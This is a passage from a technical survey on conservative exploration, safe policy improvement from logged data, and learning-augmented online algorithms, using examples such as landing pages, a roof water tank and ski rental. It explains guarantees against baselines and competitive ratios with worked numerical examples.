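2. It values this policy and all the earlier exploratory ones under the least favourable model.
3. It subtracts an allowance for the reward that each change of policy could lose because the new policy starts in a bad state.
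4. It runs the new policy if the total still reaches the floor, and otherwise runs the baseline.

The allowance in step 3 is a statistical counterpart of LAOC's reservation. The algorithm also needs a limit on how long it may be committed to a policy, so each phase can be at most one step longer than the previous one.

The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other, so it doesn't cover systems where the controller can make a mistake it can't undo, such as breaking a pump. The bound on the number of baseline steps grows with the square root of the run's length if the system never resets, but only logarithmically if it returns to the same starting state after each episode.

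Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a stockroom with space for six items and random demand. The baseline restocked to four items and earned 0.565 per step, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative learner always satisfied the condition. The same learner without this constraint often violated it in the first 15,000 steps.

Yang, Wu and colleagues extend the bandit calculation to episodic problems. With S states, A actions and H rounds per episode, the baseline constraint adds regret of order H³SAΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), where μ₀ and Δ₀ now refer to the expected reward of a whole episode. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. Their argument works for any learner whose unconstrained regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If Δ₀ is known, it is enough to run the baseline for the right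 number of episodes and then explore freely.

These results are for systems with few states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to continuous problems without estimating a model. The learner reweights data from its earlier episodes to estimate how a new policy would perform, then checks that estimate against the floor.

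### A floor under the reward actually received

A guarantee on average reward is of little use to a company that has to repay a debt from its actual earnings. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, apply the floor to the reward the learner has actually received, and guarantee it with certainty. Their rule assumes that the next trial will yield no reward, so the learner tries an alternative only if its total reward so far already reaches the floor for the end of the current round. Wu and colleagues had used the same test for adversarial rewards.

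In the landing-page example, the first trial again comes in round 10. Suppose the visitor clicks, which earns 1. The learner now has 5.5, and the floor for round 11 is 4.95, so it can try the new page again. If that visitor doesn't click, the learner still has 5.5, which is above the round 12 floor of 5.4, so it can make a third trial. Conservative UCB would have returned to the default after the first click, because a single click gives almost no information about the page's average.

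Du and colleagues also prove that the expected extra regret from caution doesn't grow with the length of the run, even logarithmically. In their simulations the learner played the default less often than earlier conservative algorithms did and had much lower regret.

This result is compatible with Garcelon and colleagues' claim of impossibility because Du and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They assume that rewards are never negative and that the default earns a known, constant amount, or at least an amount within a known range above zero, so playing the default always adds to the bank. In Garcelon and colleagues' setting, the baseline's rewards are random and depend on the state, so even returning to the baseline can bring low rewards.

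A learner that can't return to the baseline needs its slack in advance. *SHPRR* (2026), an algorithm for finding the best arm, uses a reference level that it can't play as its baseline. It must keep its total shortfall in actual rewards within a fixed budget at every trial, and high rewards replenish that budget. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) also uses additive slack, but bounds the expected loss, which may exceed the baseline's by an amount that grows only logarithmically with time.

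### Floors that don't allow saving

All the methods so far let the learner offset losses in one round with gains from earlier rounds. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* does not allow this between episodes. Its algorithm, StepMix, keeps each episode's expected reward no more than κ below the baseline's. In each round, StepMix follows the baseline with some probability and an optimistic policy otherwise. It chooses the probability so that a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward stays above that limit. As the estimates improve, it follows the optimistic policy more often.

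The constraint still adds a fixed term to the regret. This term is of order H³SAΔ₀/κ², compared with H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) when the learner can save between episodes. Forbidding saving therefore increases the term by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ, which can be large if the baseline is far from optimal and the operator allows little slack.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) applies the floor to every round, so each action's expected reward must be at least 1 − α times that of the baseline's action. In an ordinary bandit, the learner could then never try a new arm, because that arm's average reward might be zero. Lin and Moothedath avoid this problem because their actions are lists of numbers and the reward is linear in them. Their learner adds a little random noise, with weight ρ, to the baseline's action. They calculate how large ρ can be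 before the noise is likely to push the expected reward below the floor.

For example, suppose the baseline's action has an expected reward of 0.5, α is 0.1, and moving the action by one unit changes the expected reward by at most 1. The learner can then move the action by 0.05 in any direction. The limit on how fast the reward changes is a Lipschitz constant, and conservative exploration was supposed to avoid needing this kind of knowledge. A cumulative floor doesn't require it, because the learner can try a completely unknown action once it has accumulated enough reward above the floor to cover the possible loss.

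Such small changes provide little information per round, so Lin and Moothedath have the learner work on many related tasks together. If the tasks depend on the same few underlying features, data from one helps with the others. In their experiments, which included film-recommendation data, the learner did not fall below the floor and outperformed the algorithms they compared it with. However, their analysis treats the actions as independent random draws throughout, which they acknowledge is restrictive after the first stage, when the learner starts to choose actions by their estimated reward.

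### Is a high probability enough?

Supporters of the statistical bound argue that its caution is temporary, whereas ACD's safe sets don't grow with experience. As a conservative bandit learner runs, its confidence intervals shrink and its gains accumulate, so the floor eventually hardly restricts it.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows the benefits and drawbacks of caution when a learner shows users two items and sees only which one they prefer. One unconstrained algorithm started at about 86% of the baseline's performance and stayed below the floor for roughly the first 190 rounds. Its conservative counterpart never fell below the baseline, but had 2.69 times the regret. Always choosing the baseline would have led to 2.47 times the conservative algorithm's regret, and this gap would widen in a longer run.

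The main objection is that an individual run can still go badly. If a confidence interval misses the true average, nothing limits the loss. An operator who installs the learner in 1,000 buildings with δ = 0.01 should be prepared for about ten failures. Reducing δ widens the intervals fairly little, because they depend on its logarithm. Going from one in a hundred to one in a million makes δ 10,000 times smaller but only triples log(1/δ). However, this calculation holds only if the assumptions behind the intervals do, including that each arm's average never changes.

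A large bank can also allow a long run of bad results. Suppose the new page really earns 0.6 per round and the learner has shown it 10,000 times. The learner is then about 1,500 units above the floor, enough for more than 3,000 rounds with no reward. UCB wouldn't choose a page that its data showed to be worthless, but if visitors suddenly lost interest in this one, the learner would keep showing it until new data outweighed the old, and the floor would not prevent this for a long time.

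Supporters reply that, as shown earlier, a learner that does more than copy the baseline can't be certain of never doing worse unless it knows something about the system's structure. Du and colleagues' guarantee also requires such knowledge, but only a limit on how bad one trial can be. If the worst possible trial lost 100 units instead of earning nothing, the learner in the example would have to play the default 2,009 times before its first trial.

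This reply is convincing for clicks, which can only be 0 or 1, so the limits on rewards and noise hold automatically. It is weaker for a cooling plant, where the operator has to estimate how much the results of an untried policy could vary, as ACD's operator has to estimate Lipschitz constants. It also doesn't help when earlier gains can't offset later losses. A company can use extra revenue from March to cover a bad week in April, but a water utility can't use its savings on pumping to replace water missing from the tank during a fire.

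## The case for testing a new policy against the baseline before it acts

Conservative exploration tries out new policies on the live system, so the first sign that a policy is bad may be a bad day. But an operator who has run a baseline for years already has a log of its actions and their results. *Safe policy improvement* uses this log to choose a new policy before that policy makes a single decision. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, give the standard requirement. From data recorded under the baseline π†, an algorithm must return a policy π such that

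V(π) ≥ V(π†) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under π, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per round.

The guarantee allows a policy to earn up to ζ less than the baseline per episode, on average, for as long as it runs. A policy that runs one episode a day can therefore earn 365ζ less over a year. Like an additive slack, ζ is a fixed amount that doesn't shrink when the baseline earns little.

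The term δ allows for the chance that the log makes a bad policy look good. As in conservative exploration, nothing then limits the loss. With δ = 0.05, up to one operator in twenty may get a policy that loses more than ζ per episode for as long as it runs, rather than every operator having one bad day in twenty.

Returning the baseline always satisfies the requirement, so the methods differ in how often they find a better policy and in how much data they need to find one.

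### Deploying only on strong evidence

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, uses one part of the log to train a candidate policy and the other to test it. The split matters because estimates of a candidate's performance tend to be too high on the data used to choose it.

The test has to use records of what the baseline did to estimate how the candidate would have performed. *Importance weighting* does this by multiplying each record by the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the baseline's. If the baseline pumped 8 cubic metres at some tank level with probability 0.1, and the candidate would do so with probability 0.3, that record counts three times. The weight for a whole episode is the product of these ratios over all rounds. The probabilities of the next states are the same under both policies and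 cancel out, so the operator needs no model of the dynamics.

The operator deploys the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero, which means setting ζ = 0. Suppose the test covers 400 days, the estimated improvement is 4 units of reward per day, and the weighted daily differences have a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is then 40/√400 = 2. For δ = 0.05 the margin is about 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 units, so the lower bound is 0.7 and the candidate passes. If it were one of five candidates, each would have to pass at δ = 0.01, and this one would fail because the margin would rise to 4.65 units.

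Long episodes make the test much weaker. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the baseline to take each of a day's 24 actions, that day's weight in the estimate is 1.2²⁴, or about 80. A few such days can dominate the estimate. Much of the recent work therefore concerns single decisions, such as which of two treatments to give a patient.

A candidate can also fail the test because its choices are right for most patients but guesses for the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy abstain in doubtful cases. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated reward and all the policies that do nearly as well. It then modifies each near-best policy to abstain wherever it disagrees with the top one. It uses a second set of data to pick the best modified policy, valuing each abstention as a coin toss between the treatments plus a small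 bonus p.

To improve on a baseline, Sawarni and colleagues replace every abstention with the baseline's choice and test the result. They try several values of p, starting with the smallest, and return the first policy whose lower bound is positive. In more than 2,000 simulated trials with δ = 0.05, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. With at least 1,000 records, the method found improvements more often than either of two versions of the 2015 test. With 500 or fewer records, a candidate trained only to maximise estimated reward did better.

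The method has a finite-sample guarantee and an asymptotic one. For any number of records n, the abstaining policy's shortfall against the best policy in its class is, with high probability, at most of order 1/(pn), up to logarithmic factors. But this bound counts the bonuses as part of the policy's value and does not compare the policy with the baseline. That comparison depends on the final test, which uses a normal approximation, so its error rate is guaranteed to approach δ only as the test set grows.

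*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a separate scoring program picks one. A larger N gives the scorer more good answers to choose from, but also more answers that it may overrate. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising with N, while their accuracy could peak and then fall.

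The baseline here is N = 1, the model's ordinary answer. Importance weighting normally requires the probability of each answer, which companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal. Schweisthal and colleagues use ranks instead. If no two answers are alike, an answer that outscores a fraction F of the model's other answers has weight N·Fᴺ⁻¹. With N = 8, an answer at the median has weight 0.06, and one that outscores 99% of the others has weight 7.5. The operator can estimate F by sampling more answers, and needs a true reward for only one answer per prompt.

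The "no-harm" rule calculates a lower bound on the improvement for each value of N under consideration, with margins wide enough for all the bounds to hold jointly. It selects the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. In tests, it made fewer harmful choices than a rule that selected the N with the highest estimated improvement.

The no-harm guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the probability of doing at least as well as N = 1 reaches the stated level only in the limit of a large log. The approximation was poor at N = 256. With 3,973 logged prompts and one of the two scorers, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in only 85% to 90% of trials, depending on the model. A single answer can have a weight of up to 256 in this setting, so a few answers largely determine the estimate. Those intervals were for one N at a time, but the joint bounds rely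 on the same estimates.

### Departing from the baseline only where the log is thick

These tests accept or reject a whole policy. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), an algorithm from 2019, decides separately for each *state-action pair*, or one action in one state. It estimates the system's transitions by counting what followed each pair in the log. Any pair with fewer than N∧ records keeps the probability that the baseline gave it. In each state, SPIBB gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N∧ records.

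For example, suppose that at one tank level the baseline pumps 4, 6 or 8 cubic metres with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the log has 150, 400 and 240 records of these actions. With N∧ = 200, the new policy must still pump 4 with probability 0.2, even if all 150 records of that action ended badly. It pumps either 6 or 8, whichever looks better, with the remaining probability of 0.8.

The theory requires a very large N∧. If Vmax is the largest possible total reward in absolute value, S the number of states and A the number of actions, a sufficient threshold is

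N∧ = 32 Vmax² · log(8S²A²/δ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²).

Engelen and colleagues print ζ instead of ζ², but the units are consistent only with ζ². Halving ζ therefore quadruples the data required, while reducing δ adds little. A system with 50 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05 needs about 20 million records of each state-action pair to limit the loss to a tenth of Vmax.

Nobody collects that much data, so researchers choose N∧ and accept the ζ that results. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) used thresholds of 3 and 7 in its experiments. For the system above, the formula with N∧ = 3 gives a ζ of about 260 times Vmax. The values of two policies can differ by at most twice Vmax, so any policy would meet this guarantee. SPIBB with such a threshold may still be a sensible rule of thumb, but experimental results have to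 justify it.

Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by using known structure, and the original proof still applies. For example, if a robot's gripper has the same probability of failing in many different positions, the algorithm can pool the records from all of them. Thirty pairs with ten records each, too few on their own, then count as 300 records. The operator needs to know that the probability is the same across positions, but not its value.

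They also discard some actions without any data. If the worst possible outcome of one action is better than the best possible outcome of another, the second can't be optimal, whatever the probabilities are. A more exact version of this check proved impractical because one solver took six hours to settle a single pair and another had not finished after twelve.

Pooling cut the data needed to reach a given performance by a factor of more than 100 in a grid-navigation task and a rock-paper-scissors game. Discarding actions reduced it by about as much in two other tasks. But with pooling, one wrong estimate affects every pair that shares it. In three of the five tasks, some runs ended below the baseline, and they fell further below it with pooling than without.

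Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within ζ, but this is weak reassurance when ζ is so large. In rock-paper-scissors, ζ was 41.4 with N∧ = 200 and 19.1 with N∧ = 1,000. If each of the game's 20 rounds is worth one point either way, two policies can't differ by more than 40 points, so a ζ of 41.4 again rules out no possible loss.

SPIBB is also only as safe as its baseline, since it falls back on the baseline wherever the log has little data. Galesloot and colleagues add a *shield* that removes dangerous actions from both the baseline and the new policy. They use the log to calculate a range for each transition probability, then find the worst-case probability that an action leads to an unsafe state before the goal. The shield bans the action if that probability is too high. The operator has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. In a Pac-Man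 maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of 1,000 shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. In most tasks, the shield's advantage shrank as the log grew.

None of these methods work if the baseline always takes the same action in a given state. The roof tank's rule prescribes a single amount for each level, so its log records no other action. SPIBB would return the rule unchanged, and importance weighting would have no data on other amounts to reweight. To learn about other amounts, the operator would have to add some random variation to the pumping, which is a small experiment on the live system.

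Counting also fails when there are too many states to revisit. A learned model of the system can fill the gaps, but it may be badly wrong where the log has no data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a model that predicts a reward of 20 in a region the baseline almost never enters, where every real reward is negative. A policy planned with this model goes straight to that region. The paper's remedy, for a learner that keeps collecting data, is to limit how far each update can change the policy. An update may multiply an action's probability in a given state by a factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action the baseline takes 1% of the time can rise only to 1.2% before new data arrive.

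### Letting the data set the distance

Somebody still has to choose C. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate a similar cap from the baseline's own data. The operator states only α, the largest acceptable expected loss. The loss might be 1 when an action breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. The method takes a baseline whose true expected loss is at most α, a record of its actions and losses, and an optimised policy π from any source. It combines the two policies into

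π_β(a) ∝ min(π(a), β·π†(a)).

The cap β limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the baseline did, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The result is the baseline at the smallest β and the optimised policy at a large enough β.

For example, suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the optimised policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In 100 recorded uses, the baseline chose A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. A and B never failed, and C failed 4 times. The operator sets α = 15%.

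| Cap β | Share of action C | Estimated failure rate | Rate with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (baseline) | 10% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 1.79 | 31% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 33% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| 6 (optimised policy) | 60% | 24.0% | 28.3% |

The third column reweights the records as before. Choosing the largest β that looks acceptable in this column would favour values whose estimated risk is too low by chance. The last column corrects for this by adding one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. The search starts at the baseline and raises β until the corrected rate first exceeds α. A β is accepted only if every smaller β also passes, because risk need not rise steadily with β.

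Here the cap is 1.79. With 1,000 records in the same proportions it would be 2.32, and with perfect knowledge it would be 2.4. To run the combined policy, the controller draws an action from the optimised policy. It always keeps A or B, but keeps C only 30% of the time and otherwise draws again. If the operator changes α, only the cap has to be recalculated.

A test that accepts or rejects a whole policy would reject the optimised one here and leave the baseline in place. Prinster and colleagues regard this as the main difference between their method and earlier ones, which can certify a policy but can't make an unsafe one usable. But α is an absolute limit, and in the example it allows almost four times the baseline's failure rate. An operator who wants to stay close to the baseline has to set α close to the baseline's risk.

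The guarantee holds for any number of records. If losses lie between 0 and B, the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one record is swapped for another. If ε were 0.1 in the example, the ceiling would be 23.5% instead of 15%. Prinster and colleagues prove that capping the ratio makes the policy change smoothly with β, which the theorem needs, but the operator doesn't know ε in advance. One more failure of action C among the 100 records would have lowered the cap from 1.79 to 1.38.

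The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of deployment, computing them requires summing over every possible ordering of the data, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The proof doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

In one experiment, a learner chose which records to label from three datasets (robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending) under an artificial constraint. With α = 0.2, the method kept violations at the target while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the unconstrained learner. Another experiment searched for the maximum of a two-dimensional function. At all three settings of the search's randomness, the method kept violations under the target of 0.4, while without it they were well above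 the target.

The hardest test was designing sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial stand-in for protein engineering. A small language model proposed the sequences, and retraining it on its successes soon made more than 80% of its proposals infeasible. The method controlled this rate while the designs kept improving. Limits (α) above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the search wasted fewer trials. Even a limit of 0.6 allows 60% of proposals to be infeasible, so this result is more about efficiency than safety.

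A fourth experiment tested only the calibration step. Prinster and colleagues used it to set a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept was at or below the target at every level. The method also kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

None of these experiments involved a controller whose actions change the states it faces later. For the roof tank, the natural equivalent of one action is a whole day's pumping plan. The operator would also need to know the probability of each plan under both policies.

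### Bad days and changed conditions

All these guarantees concern averages, so they have the same weakness as limits on expected cost. A new pumping policy could empty the tank one day in a hundred and still satisfy them if it earned enough on the other 99. Counting each empty tank as a loss and limiting the rate of these losses to α helps, but still allows some empty tanks.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply the same objection to treating people. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, a rule that maximises the average treats everyone. They instead limit the probability that the next person is treated and ends up worse off than without treatment. This resembles the anytime bound's comparison of two policies on the same draw, except that nobody can observe one person both treated and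 untreated, so Jin and Egami use observable substitutes for harm. For outcomes that are either good or bad, their guarantee holds for any sample size if the data come from a randomised experiment, but only asymptotically if they come from ordinary records.

The other weakness is that conditions may change after the test. Importance weighting corrects for the difference between two policies, but not for changes in demand from one year to the next. For the electric-vehicle chargers in Li and colleagues' study, for example, a policy could have passed every test on pre-pandemic data and still done badly afterwards. Abstention offers some protection. Sawarni and colleagues show that if outcomes may shift by up to a given amount, committing to one treatment risks the full amount, while a coin toss risks only half, so the bonus p works as a hedge. But the operator has to guess the size of the shift.

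Supporters can reply that this assumption is easier to accept than ACD's constants, which must hold even in states the plant has never visited. A test on logged data assumes only that tomorrow's data will come from the same distribution as the log, and the operator can watch for signs that they don't. This argument is good for a website or a clinic that makes thousands of similar decisions a week. It is weaker for a water tank, where a year's log covers only 365 days and may not include a fire. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for shifts and recalibrating when one appears, but a monitor needs some data from the new conditions to detect a shift, and the policy keeps acting while the monitor collects them.

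## The case for measuring against the best possible decisions in hindsight

On the invented day at the roof tank, a policy that stays within 25% of the baseline can incur a cost of 1,080, although someone who knew the demand in advance could have kept it to 56. If the baseline performs badly, a guarantee measured against it allows the policy to perform badly too. Many researchers in online algorithms therefore treat the baseline as a means to an end. They argue that operators ultimately want low cost, so the guarantee that matters is a ratio to the offline optimum.

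A controller that stays within γ times the offline optimum also stays within γ times any baseline, including ones the operator never considered, because no policy can beat the optimum. But γ is often 2 or 3, and sometimes far more, whereas a baseline guarantee might allow a factor of 1.25.

### Consistency and robustness

This literature calls the output of a learned model *advice*, whether it is a forecast or a proposed action. The survey Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, defines two ratios for an algorithm that receives advice:

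- It is c-*consistent* if its cost is at most c times the offline optimum whenever the advice is correct.
- It is r-*robust* if its cost is at most r times the offline optimum whatever the advice.

Some papers measure consistency against the cost of following the advice. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), which is about buying energy, requires a cost of at most 1 + ε times the advice's. This bound has the same form as a baseline guarantee, but it protects the operator from doing much worse than the learned policy rather than the trusted heuristic. If the advice is optimal, the cost is also at most 1 + ε times the offline optimum.

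### Renting or buying skis

The standard example is *ski rental*. A skier can rent for 1 unit a day or buy for 10, and doesn't know how long the season will last. The offline optimum is to rent throughout if the season is shorter than 10 days and otherwise to buy on the first day. Without advice, the best deterministic strategy is the break-even rule, which is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth.

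Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proposed a rule in 2018 that uses a forecast of the season's length and a trust parameter τ between 0 and 1, where a smaller τ means more trust in the forecast. Most papers call this parameter λ, but it is not a slack. If skis cost B, the skier buys on day τB when the forecast is at least B days, and on day B/τ otherwise. Both days are rounded up. With B = 10 and τ = 0.5, a skier who expects a long season rents for four days, buys on day 5, and pays 14 in total.

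| Season | Rule with a long forecast | Break-even baseline | Optimum | Ratio to baseline | Ratio to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 14 | 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 days or more | 14 | 19 | 10 | 0.74 | 1.4 |

In a long season, the rule beats the baseline by 26% but costs 40% more than the optimum. In a five-day season, it costs 2.8 times as much as the baseline or the optimum. The rule therefore meets a robustness requirement of 3 but fails a requirement to cost at most 25% more than the baseline.

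The baseline guarantee is very restrictive here. A skier who buys on day d, before day 10, has paid d + 9 by then, while the baseline has paid d. The bound allows this only if λ is at least 9/d, so a skier with λ below 1 can't buy before day 10. In a 100-day season, that skier pays at least the baseline's 19, however good the forecast is.

### From a baseline guarantee to a competitive ratio

A baseline guarantee can lead to a competitive ratio if the baseline already has one. Suppose that on every input the learner's cost is at most (1 + λ) times the baseline's, and the baseline's cost is at most C times the offline optimum. Then

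J(π) ≤ (1 + λ) J(π†) ≤ (1 + λ) C · OPT.

This *chain rule* turns the guarantees of ERL, RCL and LAOC into competitive ratios if the baseline has a proven competitive ratio C. Additive slack adds Hb to the right-hand side. For the break-even rule, C is 1.9, because its cost is optimal in short seasons and 19 instead of 10 in all others. A learner with λ = 0.25 therefore has a competitive ratio of at most 2.375.

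Both inequalities must hold on every input, and nobody has established the second for an unproved heuristic. The roof tank's rule has no finite C. Suppose the day starts with the level at 40 and a steady demand of 6 cubic metres an hour. The rule pumps nothing in the first hour, the level falls to 34 and stays there, and the day's cost is 828. Pumping 6 every hour would have had zero cost. The rule would still have no finite C even if it had stayed close to the optimum in years of records, because C is a maximum over all possible days.

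A weaker conclusion still holds for each day separately. The learner's ratio to the optimum is at most (1 + λ) times the baseline's ratio for that day. On the original invented day, this gives 1.25 × 15.4, or about 19. An operator can calculate this figure after the fact but can't promise it in advance.

An unproved heuristic can also serve as advice to an algorithm that has a proven fallback. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to caching, where a computer must choose which of k stored pages to discard. The advice came from Least Recently Used, the usual rule in practice, whose worst-case ratio is k. The combined algorithm performed about as well as this rule in experiments, and its worst-case ratio grows only with the logarithm of k.

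The fallback is essential because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, choosing well among several policies gives no competitive ratio if all of them can do arbitrarily badly. Randomly picking either the learned policy or a robust one at the start doesn't help either, because any chance of an unbounded cost ratio makes the expected ratio unbounded.

### How much robustness good advice costs

An algorithm that does well with good advice has to give up some protection against bad advice. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof for ski rental. Suppose the forecast is for a very long season and the algorithm is (1 + τ)-consistent. If the forecast is right, the optimum is B and buying on day t costs t − 1 + B, so t can be at most τB + 1. But the season could end on day t, and the ratio would then be (t − 1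 + B)/t, which is at least

1 + (B − 1)/(τB + 1).

For large B this bound approaches 1 + 1/τ, the robustness of Purohit and colleagues' rule. No deterministic algorithm can do better on both measures at once. With B = 10 and τ = 0.5 the bound is 2.5, which the skier reaches by buying on day 6.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) states that if the skier can buy at any moment, buying at time T is r-robust exactly when T lies between B/(r − 1) and B(r − 1), and that the best consistency is then r/(r − 1). With B = 10 and r = 3, the skier can buy anywhere between times 5 and 20. With r = 2, the best worst-case ratio, the skier must buy at time 10 whatever the forecast.

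Choosing the purchase day at random improves the trade-off. Wei and Zhang prove that an algorithm with expected robustness γ has consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). For γ = 3 this bound is 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a deterministic algorithm. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) shows that the same limit applies in a graph problem even when consistency is measured against the advice's cost.

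The trade-off is much harsher when changing decisions has a high cost. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) studies a decision-maker who picks a point each round and incurs that point's cost plus the distance moved. The cost of a point rises by at least α per unit of distance from the round's lowest-cost point, but need not be convex. For some values of α and δ, no deterministic algorithm can be (1 + δ)-consistent and have any finite robustness. With δ = 0.5, a deterministic algorithm can have both properties when α = 0.5 but not when α = 0.2.

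To see how an algorithm can get stuck, suppose that its cost must stay within 1.5 times the advice's cost, and α is 0.2. The cheapest point has no cost and never moves. The algorithm starts one unit away from it, and the advice doubles this distance every round, to 2, 4 and 8. By round 3 the advice has cost 7 in movement and 2.8 in other costs, so the algorithm may exceed the advice's cost by 4.9. It can go to the cheapest point only if it can also afford to return in case the advice is right. Going there costs 4 and returning costs 8. The trip avoids the advised move of 4 and a further cost of 1.6, so it adds 6.4, which is more than the 4.9 allowed. The trip also exceeds the allowance in every later round, so the algorithm never reaches the cheapest point and its cost grows without limit. Moving there at the start would have cost 1 in total.

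Rutten and colleagues show that when both properties are possible, robustness must worsen exponentially as α and δ shrink. Their algorithm switches between the advice and the lowest-cost points, and it needs a record of accumulated costs to decide when to switch. The problem is easier if the decision is a single number and the costs are convex, in which case an algorithm with a consistency of 1.5 can have a robustness of 15.

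Antoniadis and colleagues consider how closely an algorithm can track the better of two policies when moving between their states has a cost. Their deterministic method guarantees a cost at most 9 times that of the better policy. If an operator already knows that the two policies' costs never differ by more than a factor of 9, picking either one gives a guarantee at least as good. A randomised method can reduce the factor to 1 + ε, but adds a term proportional to D/ε, where D is the cost of the most expensive move. This term is small relative to the total cost of a year of operation, but can make up most of the bound for a 24-hour episode.

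### Controllers with a competitive ratio

*Competitive control* applies these ratios to dynamical systems. In *Online Optimization with Memory and Competitive Control*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2020) give a controller with a constant ratio for a class of linear systems in which disturbances enter the same way actions do. In the tank, for example, demand changes the level just as pumping does. They also show that the best fixed linear controller can be arbitrarily worse than the offline optimum.

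Their analysis starts with a tracking problem. The controller sees a moving target each round and pays at least m/2 times its squared distance from the target, plus half the squared size of its own move. The best possible ratio is

½ (1 + √(1 + 4/m)).

The ratio is 1.6 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 0.01, so it is poor when the penalty for missing the target is small compared with the penalty for moving. If the objective penalizes acceleration instead of movement, the bound for m = 1 rises to 9.1.

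In practice, a controller must act before it observes the disturbance, so Shi and colleagues' algorithm assumes the most favourable disturbance still possible. It also recalculates what it would have done in earlier rounds with full information, and plans from those actions instead of its real ones, which keeps early mistakes from building up.

*Competitive Control* later derived the controller with the best possible ratio for general linear systems. Goel and colleagues connect it to policy regret. They consider a family of controllers that add a weighted sum of recent disturbances to a stable linear rule, and prove that some member of this family costs at most ε more than the best competitive controller. A learner whose policy regret against the family is at most R therefore satisfies

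J ≤ J(best in family) + R ≤ J(competitive controller) + ε + R ≤ c* · OPT + ε + R,

where c* is the best possible competitive ratio. This is the chain rule again, with regret in place of multiplicative slack.

If the learner knows the system, R grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If it doesn't, a baseline can keep the system stable while the learner learns. Without one, Goel and colleagues' bound includes a constant that is exponential in the size of the system. A baseline is therefore valuable even though its cost doesn't appear in the guarantee. But over a short run, R can be large compared with the optimal cost, and a bound on the total cost doesn't rule out heavy early losses.

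### Learning how far to trust a forecast

These controllers don't use forecasts, but many industrial plants run on *model predictive control*, which uses a forecast to plan the next k actions, carries out the first, and plans again at the next step. A bad forecast can make it unstable.

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) gives the controller two forecasts, one from a learned model and one that is a cautious default, such as zero disturbance. The controller plans with a weighted average of the two. The weight on the learned forecast, between 0 and 1, is its confidence in that forecast. After k steps, the controller has observed the true values for an earlier plan and can calculate which weight would have reduced the error. It then moves its confidence slightly toward that weight.

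The guarantee covers nonlinear systems with constraints, provided that the effect of a forecast error fades quickly over time. The competitive ratio is at most 1 + 2√ζ + ζ. Here ζ is a constant divided by the optimal cost, times the sum of three terms. They account for planning only k steps ahead, for the time it takes to learn the right confidence, and for forecast errors. If E and N are the total squared errors of the learned and default forecasts, weighted by how much they affect the plan, the last term is

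E · N / (E + N).

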